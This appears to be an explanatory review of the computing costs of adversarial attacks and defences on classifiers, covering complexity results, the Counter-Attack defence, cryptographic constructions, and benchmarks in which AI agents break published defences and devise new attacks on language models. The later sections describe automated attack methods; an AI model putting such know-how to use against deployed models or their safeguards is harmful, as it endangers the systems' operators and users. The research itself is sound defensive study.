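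In the worked example, ordinary training takes 0.24 seconds per image and adversarial training takes 2.64 seconds. If every attack takes 0.12 seconds, the scores are 2 and 22. By this measure, adversarial training with ten steps is better than ordinary training only if it makes attacks take more than 11 times as long to succeed.

A score of 1 is a lenient standard, because the defender has to train on the whole dataset and the attacker may need only one input. With 50,000 training images, training a classifier that scores exactly 1 takes as long as running 50,000 attacks.

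The thesis applies the score to ResNet image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every version did very badly against the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Deeper networks took slightly longer to defeat, mainly because they take longer to process each input, including the attack's queries. A defender who adds layers for this reason also slows the service for every legitimate user.

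In these experiments, Meyers tested four simple defences, such as adding noise or reducing the precision of the input, but not adversarial training, which is the most relevant one. The iterative attacks ran for at most ten steps, so stronger attacks might do better. The thesis also contradicts itself, since every ResNet met the minimum standard according to one passage, but all of them failed it according to the conclusion.

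Another paper in the thesis compares the monetary costs of training and compromising a model. According to the thesis's summary, models that cost several dollars to train "can be compromised for mere pennies".

The thesis also includes Meyers and colleagues' study of support vector machines (SVMs), in which they ran many attacks in parallel. They tested a form of adversarial retraining, which adds evading inputs to the training data and refits the model. An SVM's training time grows with the square of the number of examples, whereas the attack's time grows in proportion to the number of inputs attacked. After up to 20 rounds of retraining, a strong attack still took only milliseconds. The paper's abstract describes the growth in computing time as exponential, but the measured time grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds.

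Retraining also raised the error rate on unaltered inputs from 0.02% to about 50%, which is probably a larger increase than adversarial training usually causes. The researchers labelled all the added examples malicious, while standard adversarial training keeps each example's correct label. Their attacker also knew the gradients and could change every feature by one standard deviation, which is a large change for most data.

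### Why robust training may be the harder problem

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) argue that the defender's disadvantage is not just a limitation of current methods. They prove that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, extending the result in *Reluplex*, and that making one robust during training is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

An attacker asks whether some input near x gets a different label, while a trainer asks whether some model gives every input near x the same label as x. The trainer's question has the form "does something exist such that, for all possible responses, a condition holds?" Σ₂ᴾ is the class of yes-or-no questions of this form in which a computer can quickly check the condition for any one choice and response.

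Suppose a classifier has 20 yes/no parameters and the attacker can flip 20 yes/no features. By brute force, the attacker needs about a million evaluations, one for each combination of features. The trainer may have to check every combination for each of a million parameter settings, which would take about a trillion evaluations. Now suppose a magic box could instantly determine whether a given model has an evading input. The attacker could learn whether evasion is possible by using the box once, but the trainer might still need to use it a million times.

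Most theorists believe that some problems in Σ₂ᴾ would remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly.

The proof starts from a true-or-false formula with two groups of variables. Marro and Lombardi build a ReLU network whose parameters stand for one group and whose inputs stand for the other. Finding robust parameters means setting the first group so that no setting of the second can change the answer. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even if the network must be robust around only one input. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be perfectly robust but useless, so the problem also restricts which parameters are valid.

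Marro and Lombardi offer the result as an explanation for why attackers keep breaking published defences. But it compares two exact problems, and in practice neither side solves its problem exactly. PGD can miss evading inputs, and adversarial training doesn't prove that the network is robust. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their result covers only the worst case, but they expect the gap to matter anyway, because "exists, for all" formulas are much harder for solvers in practice than ordinary 3-SAT puzzles.

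A defender can also avoid the hard cases by choosing a simpler kind of model. For example, majority votes of large-spread trees are quick to check exactly. But optimal attacks on them are just as quick to compute, so the time needed to compute an attack doesn't protect the defender.

Marro and Lombardi list other advantages for the attacker, unrelated to complexity classes. The attacker can study the finished classifier and work on one input at a time. The defender has to commit to a model before seeing the attack, protect a large range of inputs and keep the model accurate on ordinary ones.

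### Making the attacker face the harder problem

The result applies to defences that run only during training. Marro and Lombardi also propose Counter-Attack, a defence that attacks each input the classifier receives before returning an answer. If it finds an input with a different label within distance ε of the original, it flags the original, which the service can then reject or pass to a person.

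This works because distance is symmetric. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to get x', then x is also within ε of x'. The two have different labels, so an exact attack that starts from x' will find a differently labelled input, either x or something closer. Counter-Attack therefore catches every evading input within ε of the original.

Suppose a classifier blocks numbers below 5 and accepts the rest, and ε is 1. An attacker who starts at 3 could normally evade it by moving to 5. Counter-Attack flags 5 because 4.9 is nearby and has a different label, so the attacker has to move to 6. It also flags an unaltered input of 4.5, so legitimate users near the boundary no longer get an automatic answer.

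An attacker who can move farther than ε has to find a misclassified input whose neighbours all have the same wrong label. The three questions compare as follows:

| Task | Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an ordinary classifier | Is there an input near x with a different label? | NP-hard |
| Train a robust classifier | Is there a model such that all inputs near x keep their label? | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |
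| Attack a classifier with Counter-Attack | Is there a wrongly labelled input such that all inputs within ε of it share its label? | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |

Running the defence is itself NP-hard, and the attacker's problem is now harder still. As before, this doesn't rule out easy cases. In the number example, the attacker only has to move one unit farther. For any linear classifier with unbounded real-valued features, the attacker can use the earlier distance formula with ε added. Marro and Lombardi also expect the scheme to be easy to beat when the attacker can move much farther than ε.

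The main obstacle is computing time. The experiments ran an exact solver and a set of faster attacks on about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, with nine networks per dataset. The networks were small, with at most 80,000 parameters, yet the work took 45,000 core-hours, or about 1.1 core-hours for each pairing of an image and a network. At that rate, a service that receives a million inputs a day would need about 45,000 processor cores running around the clock.

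That estimate is somewhat high for Counter-Attack, because the solver searched for the exact minimum distance, while the defence only has to determine whether that distance exceeds ε. On the other hand, the solver failed to establish the exact minimum for an average of 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Replacing the solver with ordinary gradient attacks makes the check far faster. A pool of six attacks plus random noise estimated the distance to the boundary, and its estimates were always too high, by 2% to 5% on average. With faster settings, it took about 0.7 seconds for each image and network, or eight hours in total, on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The errors were predictable enough that a defender could largely correct for them by flagging inputs at a slightly larger distance.

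The defence then loses its guarantee. Every flag is still justified, since the check has found a real evading input, but one may exist even when the check finds none. Marro and Lombardi measured the errors on ordinary test images, whereas a real attacker would look for inputs on which the check fails, for instance where the network's gradient is misleading.

Even the fast version requires a lot of extra computation for a busy service. For the network in the first table, a 100-step check takes 300 times as much computation as classifying the image. Adversarial training takes 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, but it is done only once, while the check runs on every input, including legitimate ones.

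### Borrowing hardness from cryptography

NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases of a problem are hard. A code that is hard to break for only one key in a million is worthless, so cryptography relies on problems that researchers believe are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to confirm that belief.

Some theorists have built classification problems on those assumptions. Marro and Lombardi describe a 2020 construction by Garg and colleagues in which every input must carry a valid digital signature. A signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce but anyone can check. If an attacker alters a signed image, the old signature no longer matches, so the classifier can reject the image.

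Evading inputs may still exist, since some string of bits would be a valid signature for the altered image, but an attacker would have to forge the signature to find it. If a signature has 256 bits and only one string is valid, an attacker who guesses a trillion strings per second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. Unlike a masked gradient, this obstacle would remain even if the attacker knew everything about the classifier except the secret key.

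The construction assumes that forging signatures is infeasible and that a trusted party signs the genuine inputs. The second assumption fails in most of the cases considered so far. Spammers write their own messages and malware authors build their own files, so a signature could prove who sent them but not that they are harmless. A camera could sign its photographs, but someone could still put a misleading sticker on the object before the camera records it.

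The protection comes from the signature check, not from anything the classifier has learned. Without the check, the same network would be as easy to fool as before. Ordinary training doesn't hide a secret key in the weights, and gradients usually help the attacker choose which changes to make.

Other cryptographic constructions make the computation hard for the defender. Bubeck and colleagues began this work in 2018 with tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. Degwekar and colleagues extended it in 2019 to tasks where learning a classifier with 99% accuracy under attack is as hard as solving a problem called learning parity with noise.

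In that problem, someone picks a secret subset of positions in a string of bits. Each training example is a random string with a label indicating whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. If every label were correct, a computer could recover the subset by solving linear equations, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works when enough labels are wrong.

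These tasks show that cryptographic hardness can help either side, but the theorists designed the data around the secret, so recognising digits or spam may not have the same structure.

### The price of adapting an attack

The amounts of computation given so far don't include the human work of figuring out how to attack a new defence. If a defence rounds the pixels or masks the gradient in some other way, a standard attack may fail until someone rewrites part of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts, in its history of the field, that the best way to mount a strong attack on most defences was for a person to write and run code for that particular defence.

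An expert who spends a week on this might cost $4,000. That figure is invented, but it is more than 100 times the price of the adversarial training in the first table. The finished code works on any number of inputs, so the expense matters a great deal to someone with one input but very little when spread over a million.

Experts have usually been able to break proposed defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They note that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence publishable, and that attack papers tend to break eight or more at once.

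Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can take over this job. It contains 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences, taken from the researchers' own code or other people's versions, and 24 cleaner ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a distance limit. It succeeds if its altered images reduce the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

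The agents worked in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 published defences each model got through at each stage in the March 2025 version.

| Stage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 | 15 | 18 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 | 6 | 3 |

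Many attempts ended before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to run 20 of the defences and couldn't get a gradient from another nine. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

The model fees ranged from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for o1. Including failed attempts, the fees came to about $4 for each published defence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke and about $64 for each one that o1 broke, so the more expensive model was not the better attacker.

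Success rates rose quickly. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and that a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the course exercises. These use ideas from real defences in simplified code, so handling messy software accounted for much of the remaining difficulty. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is probably well below what they could achieve now.

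Failed attempts also matter less to an attacker than they do in a benchmark score, because the attacker can try an agent for a few dollars and hire an expert only if it fails. At the 37% success rate, the attacker would avoid the $4,000 expense in more than a third of cases.

Agents have also begun to improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested new attacks on language models under a fixed computing budget, without human involvement. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on, so they still depended on published human work.
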